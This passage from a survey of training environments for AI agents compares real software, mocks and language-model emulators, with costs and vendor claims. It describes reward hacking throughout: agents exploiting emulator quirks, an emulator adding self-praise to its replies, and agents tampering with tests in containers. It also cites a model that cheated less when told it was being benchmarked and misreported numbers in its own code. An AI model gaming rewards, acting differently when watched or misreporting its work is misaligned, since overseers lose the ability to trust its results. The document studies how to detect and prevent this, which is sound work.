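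If the judge accepts bad work, an agent can be rewarded for it even when the tools work correctly. When Tang and colleagues tested their judge, only 72% of the rollouts it accepted were correct according to a rule-based scorer. The true figure is probably higher, because when they checked by hand 20 rollouts that the scorer had marked wrong, half were right. In seven of those ten, the scorer had required an exact match, and in the other three its reference answer was malformed.

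**Leaked answers.** Sun and colleagues gave their search emulator the answers to make up for gaps in its knowledge. When the prompt asks for useful documents, the emulator can therefore write a page containing the answer even if the agent's query is vague. A real search engine would need a better query. The agents still did well with Google afterwards, so any habit of writing vague queries did not cancel out what they had learned.

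*Qwen-AgentWorld* also puts the reference answer in the search emulator's prompt, with an instruction not to reveal it. In one example, the emulator identifies a query as unrelated to the answer and returns results that don't mention the answer. One example doesn't establish how often leaks occur. The agent's behavior is better evidence, because an agent that often found the answer in the search results would learn to stop there, and the agent trained on this emulator learned to open more pages.

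The Qwen Team also reported an exploit, but it came from the emulator rather than the agent. The emulator learned to add self-praise to its replies. The team fixed this by adding code checks, making the scoring stricter, and removing the emulator's reasoning before the judge saw the reply.

*Firefly* (2026) describes an emulator designed not to invent convenient results. It searches recorded calls to real tools for one with the same meaning as the agent's call. If it finds one, it returns the real output, and otherwise it returns an error. The agent can no longer benefit from an invented success, but it may also get an error for a sensible call that nobody recorded. In successful rollouts, 75.8% of calls exactly matched the reference solution, while in failed ones 66.8% differed from it in a major way. Some failed rollouts may have taken valid routes that the recordings didn't cover.

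*Gecko* (2026) also uses invented replies but controls them more closely. It checks the tool's name and inputs, partly with fixed rules, before the emulator replies, and it keeps a running estimate of the state. The paper uses it to rehearse a plan before an agent calls real tools. The same checks would help in training, though the estimated state can still be wrong.

### Do gains on real tools rule out exploits?

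The Qwen Team raises the objection that an agent trained on an emulator might improve by exploiting the emulator's quirks or by using answers that leak from its instructions. A trick that works only on the emulator can't raise a score on a real database, and the team says that testing its agents on real tools, with tasks that shared nothing with the training data, "eliminates this concern".

That reasoning does show that the improvement on the tests came from useful skills rather than emulator tricks. But the agents may also have learned tricks, because training can teach both. Suppose an agent learns to read every page of a customer's orders and also learns to trust any confirmation. If the first habit lets it solve 15 more real tasks and the second causes it to fail three it would have solved, its score still rises by 12 tasks, which hides the bad habit.

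Average scores make this harder to see. On MCPMark, training with control instructions raised the success rate from 16.7% to 30.0% on file systems, from 28.6% to 47.6% on Postgres and from 25.0% to 42.9% on Notion. The rate stayed at 17.4% on GitHub and at zero on Playwright, a tool for controlling web browsers. The GitHub tasks may be too hard for this agent, but the rate could also have stayed the same because the agent picked up some useful skills along with some habits that fail on the real GitHub.

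A test on real tools catches an exploit that ruins the agent, as the robot's falls show. It is much less likely to catch one that affects only a few tasks or appears only when nobody checks the final state. For example, an agent that sends a duplicate refund after an unclear reply may never receive an unclear reply in 127 test tasks.

A developer could check more directly by taking the rollouts that earned full reward in the emulator, repeating their calls on the real tools or a careful mock with the same starting records, and counting how many rollouts still succeed. The share that fails would estimate how much of the reward came from the emulator's mistakes. Some would fail for other reasons, such as different order numbers, so the developer would need to read a sample of the failures. If the share grew during training, that would be strong evidence that the agent was learning to exploit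 the emulator.

### Why the rates can't rank the options

A model cheated on 22% of command-line tasks when told to, while five out of 25 AgentDojo tools don't match their descriptions, whether or not any agent has gained from the mismatch. Because these figures measure different things, they don't show that real software and mocks are about equally exploitable. There is no similar figure for emulators.

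Which exploits get reported also depends on where people look. Coding environments get the most attention, partly because many developers train on them and partly because evidence is easy to collect. If an agent edits a test, there is a changed file to find and anyone can rerun the code, whereas an agent that persuades an emulator to grant a refund leaves a conversation that looks ordinary, with no correct reply to compare it with. The many exploits reported in real containers are therefore weak evidence that emulators are safer.

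Searches for cheating also miss cases where a benchmark wrongly fails the agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong in an audit of failed attempts from five benchmarks. Most of the errors came from the verifier, and the rest from broken tasks. In one case, WebArena failed an agent that had given the correct list of books.

The cheating rate also depends on the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, which tested agents on the same 25 scenarios in 11 environments. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Someone who tested two environments, each with a different model, could easily mistake a difference between the models for one between the environments.

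A model's rate of cheating in a single environment can depend heavily on the prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes adding one line to a prompt to tell the agent that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring its behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed. Reviewers can also easily miss exploits. peralice first took several flagged attempts for grader errors because the agent's explanation sounded honest, then found that the agent had misreported the numbers in its own code.

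Planting known flaws would allow fairer comparisons. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants loopholes in existing environments, such as a hidden file with the solution, and a program records whenever an agent uses one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies a similar method to command-line tasks and argues that reviewing transcripts is less reliable because experts and model judges can make mistakes.

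The method could work for all three options. A developer could build the lamp shop as real software, a mock and an emulator, remove the refund limit from each, and train identical agents on them. In all three, the recording program would only need to compare each requested refund with the price of the order. This would show how quickly agents learn to use the same flaw in each environment, but not how many flaws each kind of environment has to begin with. For emulators, that number is still unknown.

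## Mixed designs in published training systems

Real software, mocks and emulators fail in different ways, so many developers use one to make up for another's weaknesses. A training environment that simulates a lamp shop might run real order software, send its email to a mock mail server and use a language model to play the customer. Published systems combine the three options in six main ways.

### Real applications with saved starting data

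The most faithful design puts a real application in a container, fills it with believable data and restores that data after each attempt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPMark*, describe a cycle of four steps for each of the test's 127 tasks. In the lamp shop, the steps would be:

1. A script loads the shop with customers and orders, including order 1042.
2. The agent calls the shop's tools until it finishes or runs out of turns.
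3. A second script checks the final records, for example that the order shows one refund of $40.
4. The system restores the starting data.

The main drawback is that there are fewer tasks, because people have to write them. Each MCPMark task took an expert three to five hours, even with language models drafting the instructions and the checking scripts, which average 210 lines. Li, Zhao and colleagues report that each Tool Decathlon task took a graduate student four to six hours, plus about five hours for every round of review. At five hours each, the 3,315 tasks in the run by Wang and colleagues would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

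In return, the agent gets awkward replies that mocks seldom produce. In Tool Decathlon, 15% to 35% of rollouts, depending on the model, included an overlong reply, such as the full source of a web page or every row of a database. Most models succeeded less often in those rollouts.

An agent using a real application still depends on a tool server, the program that turns its tool calls into requests to the application. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that many open-source tool servers had bugs or lacked functions the tasks needed, so they repaired some and wrote others.

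The test suites MCPMark and *MCP-Atlas* (2026) both rely partly on live services. MCPMark runs its files, database and browser locally but reaches Notion and GitHub over the internet. *MCP-Atlas* fixes the versions of 36 tool servers and restarts their containers between tasks. This makes the servers repeatable, but those for Google Maps and GitHub still pass on whatever the live service returns that day.

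*MCP-Universe RL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system built on the same plan. The agent reaches every environment through the same kind of tool interface, and the system manages each one with four operations: create, reset, check that it works, and destroy. When many tasks share a setup, the system keeps a pool of running environments and resets them between rollouts. When each task has its own code repository, it starts a new container each time.

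They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to fix bugs in real repositories. Its success rate on the training tasks rose from about 11% to about 43% in 60 steps. Starting a container takes memory, while generating text takes accelerator time, so they kept the accelerators busy by letting more rollouts generate at once than start at once. This raised throughput from 147 to 410 tokens per second without running more containers.

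The weak point in this system is that the hidden tests run inside the same container the agent has edited through a command line, so an agent could alter something the tests depend on. Copying only the agent's code changes into a clean container would block most such tampering, but it would require starting a second container for every rollout.

#### Restoring the middle of a rollout

A system that can save and restore an environment can also train on one part of a task at a time. *WEFT* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2026) divides a long task into parts with separate checks. The parts of the lamp task might be finding the order, refunding it and emailing the customer. To train on the refund, the system restores the records as they stood after the order was found, has the agent attempt the refund several times from there, and compares those attempts only with each other.

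When the reward covers only the refund instead of the whole rollout, training can credit the few calls that produced the refund. But that reward doesn't penalize a choice that passes its check and causes trouble later, such as refunding the lamp before learning that the customer wanted an exchange.

Mao and colleagues use generated code in place of real applications, which makes the state easy to save. All rollouts share one running copy of each tool service, but each rollout has its own database and files. DeepSeek's system for saving container disks could probably support the same method with real software, using more resources per restore.

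### A mock at the edge of a real application

Real applications often depend on services that can't run in a container, such as a bank or another company's website. A developer can run the real application and imitate only those outside services. In the lamp example, WooCommerce would process the refund with its own code, then send the payment request to a mock bank and the confirmation to a mail server that stores every message without delivering it. The verifier could check the stored messages as well as the order, and catch an agent that refunds the right amount but emails the customer twice.

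Tool Decathlon uses Poste.io, a real mail server, where the developers can create dozens of invented email accounts on one machine. In MCPMark, the agent controls a real browser, but the researchers wrote some of the pages to test particular skills, such as logging in past a Cloudflare check.

This arrangement keeps the application's rules, makes the responses of outside services repeatable, and removes the risk of paying or emailing real people. But it leaves out the cases where an outside service refuses a request. If a mock bank approves everything, WooCommerce never runs the code that deletes the refund and returns an error, so the agent may learn to promise the customer money without reading the reply. A developer can program the mock bank to decline some payments, but it should decline the same ones in all 16 rollouts of a task. Otherwise, GRPO will reward or penalize the agent for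 the bank's decision.

The mock also needs its own container. If it shares one with an agent that has a command line, the agent could read a login code in the stored mail or write a payment approval itself.

### Code for the records and a model for the words

Many systems use ordinary code to handle every record and a language model only to write text, because code is good at updating an order but bad at writing a believable message from an annoyed customer. In τ-bench, for example, the tools are ordinary code and a language model plays the customer.

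Mao and colleagues vary the simulated customer to get more practice out of each task. The customer takes on a persona and makes its requests one at a time, in the order the task requires, stating each one fully, partly or vaguely. In another version, the agent receives the whole job in one written brief. All versions use the same starting records and the same verifier.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s invented search worlds, a database likewise holds the facts and a model writes the pages. In one world, 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030, and the model writes population records and news stories consistent with that fact.

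Using a model only to write text adds variety while reducing determinism only slightly, since the records still change by fixed rules. It requires one model call per message, which is usually far fewer than one per tool call. However, the model's text can contradict the records. If the simulated customer asks about order 1024 when the database has the lamp under 1042, the agent fails even if it acts correctly. Code can catch many of these errors by comparing every order number and amount in the text with the database before the agent sees it.

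The coded part can also have faults, and Mao and colleagues use the rollouts to find them. After each round, a language model examines the failures and decides whether the agent, the tools, the task or the check caused them. Another model revises the faulty part, and new rollouts test the repair. Three rounds of repair cut tool-call errors in the selected training rollouts by 45.5% and raised scores on three outside tests by 3.7 to 5.3 points. The tasks and the number of rollouts stayed the same, so this is good evidence that repairing environments helps.

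The model may misattribute an agent's failure to a correct check and loosen the check. To guard against this, Mao and colleagues have a separate model score some trial rollouts, and they train only on tasks where its scores correlate with those of the coded check.

### Recorded replies with an emulator behind them

Recordings can answer calls that real tools have answered before, and an emulator can answer the rest. The best-known early example is StableToolBench, which Zhicheng Guo and colleagues published in 2024. They wanted to save an older test that relied on thousands of public web services, many of which had changed or shut down. Their server handles each call in order:

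1. It looks for the same call among its stored replies and returns the stored reply if there is one.
2. If there is none, it tries the real service.
3. If the service fails, a language model writes a reply from the service's documentation and recorded examples.
4. The server stores the new reply for next time.

In 2025, Guo and colleagues followed StableToolBench with MirrorAPI, which replaces the general model with one trained on recorded requests and replies from more than 7,000 services. Both were developed for testing, but the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) cites StableToolBench as evidence that developers can create large amounts of data without real services.

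Using recorded replies where they match a call reduces cost and makes replies more deterministic. If recordings covered 90% of the 836,000 calls estimated for the run by Wang and colleagues, the cost of emulation would fall from $1,500 to about $150. However, with ten calls per rollout and a 90% chance of a match each time, about 65% of rollouts would still contain at least one invented reply.

Errors are most likely in those mixed rollouts. A recording may show that the lamp cost $40, but if the emulator has to produce an invoice that nobody recorded, it may write $55. Putting the relevant recordings in the emulator's prompt reduces such contradictions. Recordings suit tools that only read data, as do the shared tables of emulated replies that Lyu and colleagues use.

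The recordings also tend to cover a smaller share of the agent's calls as training changes those calls. If the emulator gives more favorable results than the real service, training can even push the agent toward unusual calls that miss the recordings. *Firefly* avoids this by returning an error when no recording matches.

### Recordings that train the emulator

Recordings can also teach an emulator how tools behave in general. The Qwen Team used more than 10 million recorded interactions, from three kinds of source, to train the emulators in *Qwen-AgentWorld*:

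- The team's own infrastructure, where agents carried out generated tasks around the clock. It included containers, tool servers and persistent command lines, along with Android, browser and desktop systems on machines running Ubuntu, macOS and Android.
- Public records, such as terminal recordings and logs of tool calls in open-source projects.
- Rollouts left over from the development of Qwen's other models.

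The team removed the agents' reasoning and kept only their actions and the environments' replies. It then trained the emulator to predict each reply from everything that came before it. The emulator can learn almost nothing from some replies, such as those of a tool that repeats its input. For those, the team trained on only 5% or 10% of the text but kept the rest as context for later turns.

The Qwen Team had to clean the recordings heavily. For the stage that taught the emulator to reason before replying, it kept 7,094 of 10,250 candidates. It also dropped screen-based recordings with captchas or web errors and cut out cycles in which an agent got a garbled reply and tried again. This cleaning made sense because the emulator should learn replies that follow from the agent's actions. But real services fail in these ways, and the walking-robot simulators showed the problem with leaving failures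 out of the recordings. The team can put some failures back with control instructions.

This design adds variety because one emulator can imitate services that nobody has built. It also improves fidelity over a general model, as the OpenClaw results showed. But a team must run real software at scale before the emulator can replace it, and most small developers can't do that. Those with some recordings can use DreamGym's approach and finish training on the real tools.

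A developer may not need recordings of the exact service to train an emulator of it. In one experiment, the Qwen Team ran the last stage of emulator training on command-line recordings only. On its 100-point fidelity test, the score for command lines rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and the scores for software engineering, search and tool servers rose by 11.5, 11.8 and 5.0 points. The team concludes that the emulator had learned how environments in general respond to actions. However, the gains in the other three areas appeared within the first ten training steps. That fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that the emulator quickly learned what a well-formed reply looks like.

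### A different method for each kind of tool

Large laboratories often choose the method by domain. Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory that makes the Kimi models, did so for Kimi K2 in 2025. It collected more than 3,000 descriptions of real tools from GitHub and generated over 20,000 invented ones. A simulator answered all the calls, including those to real tools. It updated a stored state after every call and deliberately returned some partial failures. A language model then checked each rollout against written criteria, and Moonshot kept only those that passed.

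Kimi K2's developers ran real code in containers for software engineering, where they considered authenticity crucial. Simulated and real environments also served different stages of training. The model learned to imitate simulated rollouts along with real coding ones. The reinforcement learning stage that the Kimi K2 report describes used real repositories with tests that run, on a system that could hold more than 10,000 containers at once.

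This division limits the damage an emulator can do, because an agent trained by imitation isn't optimizing a reward. But if the simulator wrongly approves a $400 refund on the lamp, the rollout looks like a success and may pass the filter. Keeping only successes therefore selects for simulator mistakes that favor the agent.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) goes further toward real execution:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Environment | Source of the tasks |
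|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real web search | Generated |
| Coding | 24,667 | Real repositories | GitHub |
| Running code to solve problems | 5,908 | Real notebooks | Existing problems |
| General tools | 4,417 | Generated code | Generated |

About 95% of these 85,267 tasks use real tools. Generated environments cover cases where no ready-made real one existed, such as planning a trip under complicated budget rules.

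Each group has its own test of quality. A language-model agent installed the software for each repository, and DeepSeek kept the result only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no others. For the general tools, an agent built 1,827 environments:

1. It collected data from the internet, or generated it, and stored it in a database.
2. It wrote tools to read the database.
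3. It proposed a simple task, along with one program to solve it and another to check the answer. The solving program could use only the tools and its own logic, never the database itself.
4. It made the task harder step by step, updating both programs and adding tools when necessary.

DeepSeek then trained a model on the tasks and discarded any task the model never solved in 100 attempts. The solving program guards against impossible tasks like those reviewers found in Agent World Model's environments. The filter protects less well against loopholes, because it also keeps tasks that the model can pass only by cheating.

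In a sample of 50 of these tasks, the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp solved 12% and the best closed model 62%, so at least 25 of the 50 were possible but too hard for the DeepSeek model. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that V3.2-Exp solved 20.1% of Tool Decathlon. DeepSeek reports 35.2% for V3.2, which has the same architecture and never trained on the test's tools. The improvement is encouraging, but DeepSeek also changed how the model reasons between tool calls and put more resources into reinforcement learning, so the environments may explain only part of the gain.

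Training systems reported in 2026 still divide environments by domain but draw their tasks from different sources. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes separate production lines for general and coding environments. The general line reconstructs real workflows, partly from failures that DeepSeek's employees reported. The coding line uses work sessions from employees and outside partners, as well as popular public repositories. DeepSeek also trains a model to write the tasks, rewarding it for difficulty and correctness. This should bring training closer to real use, though mostly that of DeepSeek's staff and partners, whose work may have little in common with retail customer support.

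*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes one pipeline for generated environments and another for real tools. The first maps which tools supply inputs to others. For example, get_order returns the amount that issue_refund needs. The pipeline then builds each task as a path through that map, so no task requires a tool that doesn't exist.

For the real tools, the developers searched a public registry of tool servers. They kept the servers that an agent could reach without a purchase or a private key, tried each tool with realistic inputs, and dropped those that returned errors. This provides real data with almost no building work, but it skews the collection towards lookup tools, which are most of what free public servers offer. Mailboxes, payment systems and company databases nearly always require a key. The real half therefore probably gives little practice at changing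 records, where a wrong call does the most harm.

Simulation can also supply all the demonstrations. The developers of Solar Open, another open model, produced 177,375 simulated training examples, about 3 billion tokens. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), training on these alone brought the model to 60 points on τ²-bench without reinforcement learning aimed at that benchmark. But τ²-bench's tools are mocks, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model would work with real services.

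These reports are useful records of practice, but they are weak evidence about which method is best because they describe what a laboratory built and seldom what it tried and dropped. DeepSeek's choice of real search, for instance, doesn't mean that DeepSeek found emulated search to be worse. The Qwen Team is a partial exception, because it reports failed ways of training its emulator. In one, a judge guessed whether a reply came from a real environment. The emulator barely improved, because the judge had no sound basis for choosing when the real and emulated replies were nearly identical.

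### Changing the backend without changing the agent

Using several methods at once is easier if the agent reaches them all in the same way. OpenEnv is an open-source project that provides such an interface. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), which the project's maintainers wrote, explains how it works. Each environment runs as a server, and the training system controls it with three commands:

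- `reset()` starts a new rollout.
- `step()` sends the agent's action and returns the reply, the reward and whether the rollout is over.
- `state()` returns the current state.

Many environments also describe their tools through the Model Context Protocol, so agents outside the training system can use them. A team could begin with a mock lamp shop and later replace it with WooCommerce, keeping the same issue_refund and get_order tools. The training code and the agent's tool list would stay the same.

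MCP-Universe RL shows that one interface can support very different backends. Luo, Yang and colleagues trained the same model with the same settings on real repositories, live web search and Agent World Model's generated shops, changing only a short file that describes each task. The success rate on the training tasks rose from about 22% to 52% in search and from about 48% to 55% in the generated environments. The tasks differ too much to rank the backends by these figures.

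A shared interface lets programmers swap backends, but the agent may still notice the change because replies can differ in their error messages, delays and default values. Performance also depends on how the task is worded. Turing, a company that built a calendar environment for OpenEnv, reported that agents succeeded about 90% of the time when a task named calendars by their identifiers, and about 40% when it described them in ordinary words.

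In OpenEnv, the environment calculates the reward, so a team that replaces a mock with real software may also replace the verifier by accident and then mistake a more lenient check for a better environment. A safer approach is to use the same check for every backend, such as a script that reads the final orders in a common format.

System failures can also be scored as agent failures. Sergio Paniego, one of OpenEnv's maintainers, trained a model to paint by writing code. When the image took too long to render or the scoring program was unavailable, the attempt received a zero, the same score as a bad painting. He changed the code to return no score in those cases and left the attempts out of training. Any team that moves from mocks to containers should do the same, because containers fail more often and some of the agent's best rollouts will otherwise be penalized.

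Results also depend on the harness, the program that manages the agent's prompts, memory and tool calls. Peng and colleagues built Orchard so that the same containers could work with different harnesses. When they moved their assistant agent to a stronger harness without retraining it, the share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 59.6% to 73.9%. This gain is larger than most gaps between real and emulated tools in the training experiments, so a team comparing two backends has to keep the harness fixed.

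## What developers say about the choice

Published reports describe the environments that laboratories built but rarely explain why they rejected others. Some of the reasons appear in interviews, prices and sales pitches, though almost everyone who talks about training environments has a stake in one kind.

The most useful interviews appear in an early 2026 article by Barber and Denain for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They collected answers from 18 people, nine on calls and nine in writing, at environment startups, large laboratories and "neolabs", which are newer model developers such as Cursor. They don't say how many came from each group, and they mostly quote startup founders and neolab researchers. The sample is small and self-selected, and founders profit if laboratories believe that good environments are hard to build.

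### Cheating first, then the supply of good tasks

Buyers and sellers agreed that the main quality problem was exploitability, which the industry usually calls reward hacking. One neolab researcher called robustness against it "the minimum". For example, a model might search for a published solution or look for the fix in later versions of a code repository. A founder said closing such loopholes takes many rounds of revision. Reward hacking remained the top concern even though models had become less likely to cheat over the previous year.

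The interviewees' second concern was throughput, by which they meant how quickly people can write sound tasks. Most research papers use the term for tool calls or containers per second. One founder said that the speed of task writing alone limited the company's revenue. Finding experts is easier than supervising them, for example by making sure that contractors don't hand the work to a language model. Faster containers wouldn't speed up task writing. An emulator that also invents tasks might, but someone would have to check them.

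In *How to Train Your Agent*, a talk about an email assistant, Corbitt says realistic environments and reward functions are the two hardest problems in reinforcement learning.

Barber and Denain don't discuss emulated tools. Their examples are code repositories, which are real software, and mocks of products such as Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal. This omission is weak evidence that laboratories avoid emulators, because a laboratory can prompt its own model to imitate a tool without buying anything.

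### What a laboratory pays

Barber and Denain collected these prices:

| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its verifier | Usually $200 to $2,000 |
| An especially complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| Contract with a vendor | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

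Several interviewees agreed on the usual range for a task, but the $300,000 figure came from one person. Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the vendor sell to other laboratories. Exclusivity keeps rivals from training on the same material but doesn't make the copy more faithful.

One copied application can support hundreds of tasks. Over 200 tasks, a $20,000 copy adds $100 per task and a $300,000 copy adds $1,500. Over 1,000 tasks, the expensive copy adds only $300 per task, so a faithful copy is much easier to justify for a product that the laboratory will use heavily. Generated mocks cost far less than either copy. With ten tasks per environment, even the higher estimate for Agent World Model's pipeline is 41 cents per task. The cheapest task in the table costs nearly 500 times as much.

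According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 each, $1 billion would buy 5 million tasks, and at $2,000 each it would buy 500,000. For comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

Purchases are also only part of total spending, because laboratories build environments themselves to avoid vendors' margins and keep their training priorities secret. The difficulty of the work pushes them toward outside vendors as well, according to a comment reported by Shafaq News from Jennifer Li, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in such vendors. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest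 Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, but gives no separate figure for environments.

### The argument for expensive tasks

The clearest case for paying more comes from Mechanize, a startup that builds environments. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start with the cost of training on one task. They assume that a rollout will soon use 500,000 tokens, that a token costs what customers pay for Grok 4's output ($15 per million), and that each task gets 64 rollouts:

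500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480

If a laboratory reuses the task in five training runs, it spends $2,400 on training. Erdil and colleagues argue that most of this money is wasted if the laboratory spends only $100 on the task itself, because a model learns little from a poor task. In August 2025 they predicted that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Most of the prices that Barber and Denain found a few months later were lower.

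The calculation depends on choices a laboratory can change. Rollouts at the time averaged about 100,000 tokens, which gives a total of $480. With 16 rollouts per task instead of 64, even the longer rollouts cost $600 in total, and the laboratory could spend the savings on more tasks. He and colleagues found that extra tasks helped more than extra rollouts, at least for small models.

The calculation also depends on the size of the model. Wang and colleagues used about 30 rollouts per task. If each rollout took 10,000 tokens at 50 cents per million, both hypothetical figures, the computing for one task would cost 15 cents. By Mechanize's reasoning, that team would be foolish to pay $200 for a task. Vendors who sell to the largest laboratories and researchers who train 8-billion-parameter models can therefore reach different conclusions about cheap tasks, each correct for their own budgets.

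A high price doesn't guarantee a good task. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article about China's training-data trade, describes an order worth 5 million yuan (about $740,000) that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price per item fell to 1.5 to 3 yuan. Workers labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) notes that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and that a check of 138 of its tasks found serious problems in 59.4%.

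### What the vendors promise

Investors have put a lot of money into companies that build simulated workplaces. These companies' statements about quality are sales claims, and none of the claims below includes a measured rate of cheating.

Plato copies the software and tasks of office jobs such as customer support and accounting, and pays professionals to rebuild their own work as simulations. It raised $16 million in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*. Plato says checking both the result and how the agent reached it stops the agent from gaming the test. Such checks could catch an agent that reads the answer from a hidden file. But each check is another piece of code or another judge that can be wrong, and a strict check may penalize a sound but unusual method.

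Bespoke Labs builds simulated companies with code, logs, support tickets, email and Slack threads. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes the company's view that better practice environments matter more than bigger models. The company sells such environments, so it has a commercial interest in that view. Its backers include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which suggests that some insiders agree, but these are personal investments and don't show what the laboratories buy.

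Halluminate, a nine-person company that simulates financial work, raised $30 million. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Fortune that four of the top five American laboratories with closed models are paying customers (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). Wu also estimates that environments must double in complexity every six to eight months for the best models to keep learning from them. Over two years, that would make them 8 to 16 times as complex. Wu has a commercial interest in this estimate because his company sells new environments, but it is consistent with the practice of one of Barber and Denain's interviewees, who described dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A laboratory can still keep a copied application and replace only its tasks.

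A fourth company, Alterra Labs, raised $12.5 million to simulate clinical work. Its founder, Akash Kapoor, says models can learn to operate medical software without learning when to leave a patient alone (Shao, 2026, *Alterra Labs announces $12.5 million seed round*). If Kapoor is right, even a perfect copy of a hospital's record system would be a poor training environment unless doctors helped design the verifier.

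### Positions on emulation

Researchers disagree more openly than vendors about whether a language model should answer tool calls:

| Source | Stated position | What favors that position |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Emulation complements real environments and isn't meant to cut costs | The team already had real sandboxes, millions of recordings and its own large emulator |
| Li, Inan and colleagues | Emulation should replace environment code | They had strong commercial models and eight GPUs, and wanted to cover many domains |
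| *Agent World Model* | Emulation is unreliable, and too expensive and inefficient for reinforcement learning | A limited computing budget made a model call at every step costly |
| Erdil and colleagues | Laboratories should buy fewer, better tasks made by experts | Their company sells them |

The Qwen Team's report, *Qwen-AgentWorld*, says emulated tools can replace real ones where real execution isn't feasible, such as for irreversible operations and private company systems, and can create difficulties that real tools rarely produce. The report also says that emulation needs no dedicated sandboxes, which saves money, so "not for cost reduction" is an overstatement. A smaller developer without recordings like the team's might have to buy some. Huxiu reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete record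 of a workplace task.

Li, Inan and colleagues call custom environments "heavy" and "brittle" and propose putting the effort into prompts and tool descriptions instead. Their system still depended on environment code for office tasks, where sample rollouts from the real software guided the emulator. They acknowledge that simulated replies may be biased in ways that differ from real deployments.

*Agent World Model* objects to having a model invent the tools' replies but accepts a model as the judge. This division is reasonable because the judge runs only once per rollout.

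### Rules of thumb

**How many wrong rewards to accept.** Barber and Denain's interviewees name no acceptable error rate, and one says that a high reward must mean the agent solved the task. Published systems are more lenient. *Agent World Model* accepts errors in building its environments and also reports a test of how often a judge contradicts itself. Three models each judged the same 100 rollouts five times. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict at least once on 9.2% of the rollouts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 18.0% and Qwen3.5 on 23.7%. The developers considered GPT-5.1 reliable enough for training. In theory, random disagreement of this size only slows learning, but the test can't detect a judge that makes the same mistake all five times.

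Several interviewees want the model to pass a task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. This rule suits large groups of rollouts, because at a 2% pass rate the chance of at least one success is 28% in a group of 16 and 73% in a group of 64. One founder would accept a task that the model never passes, but only if a person has solved it without seeing the answer.

Barber and Denain report no schedule for reading rollouts, though some interviewees want tools for inspecting and editing them. If one rollout in 64 succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of +7.9, about twice that of a lone success among 16. A single cheat that succeeds on a hard task is therefore strongly reinforced, and checking the minimum pass rate doesn't reveal the cheating. Developers with little time should read the first successes on the hardest tasks.

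According to Huxiu, Chinese laboratories now judge each supplier by training with and without its data to measure what the data adds, and they permanently drop suppliers whose data is poor. This comparison measures what buyers care about most, but it can mislead them if they choose a bad test. The same article describes companies selling practice sets from the same sources as public benchmarks, which would raise a model's benchmark score without making it much more useful.

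Laboratories usually train coding agents on real repositories, because setting one up is cheap enough to do for a single task. Live commercial services are harder to use. Amazon, for example, has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over a shopping agent. Laboratories therefore pay for copies or work with the product's owner, as OpenAI has with Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain can only infer that these partnerships include building environments. One laboratory researcher warned that most website copies are buggy, hastily generated by AI and useless for training, but Wang and colleagues trained on generated environments with known bugs and still improved their agents.

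Speed matters most when developers train agents by imitation, which needs only one good rollout per task and so suits tasks that lack a reliable verifier. A founder said that labs behind the leaders prefer imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. Volume matters more for imitation than for reinforcement learning, and exploits matter less.
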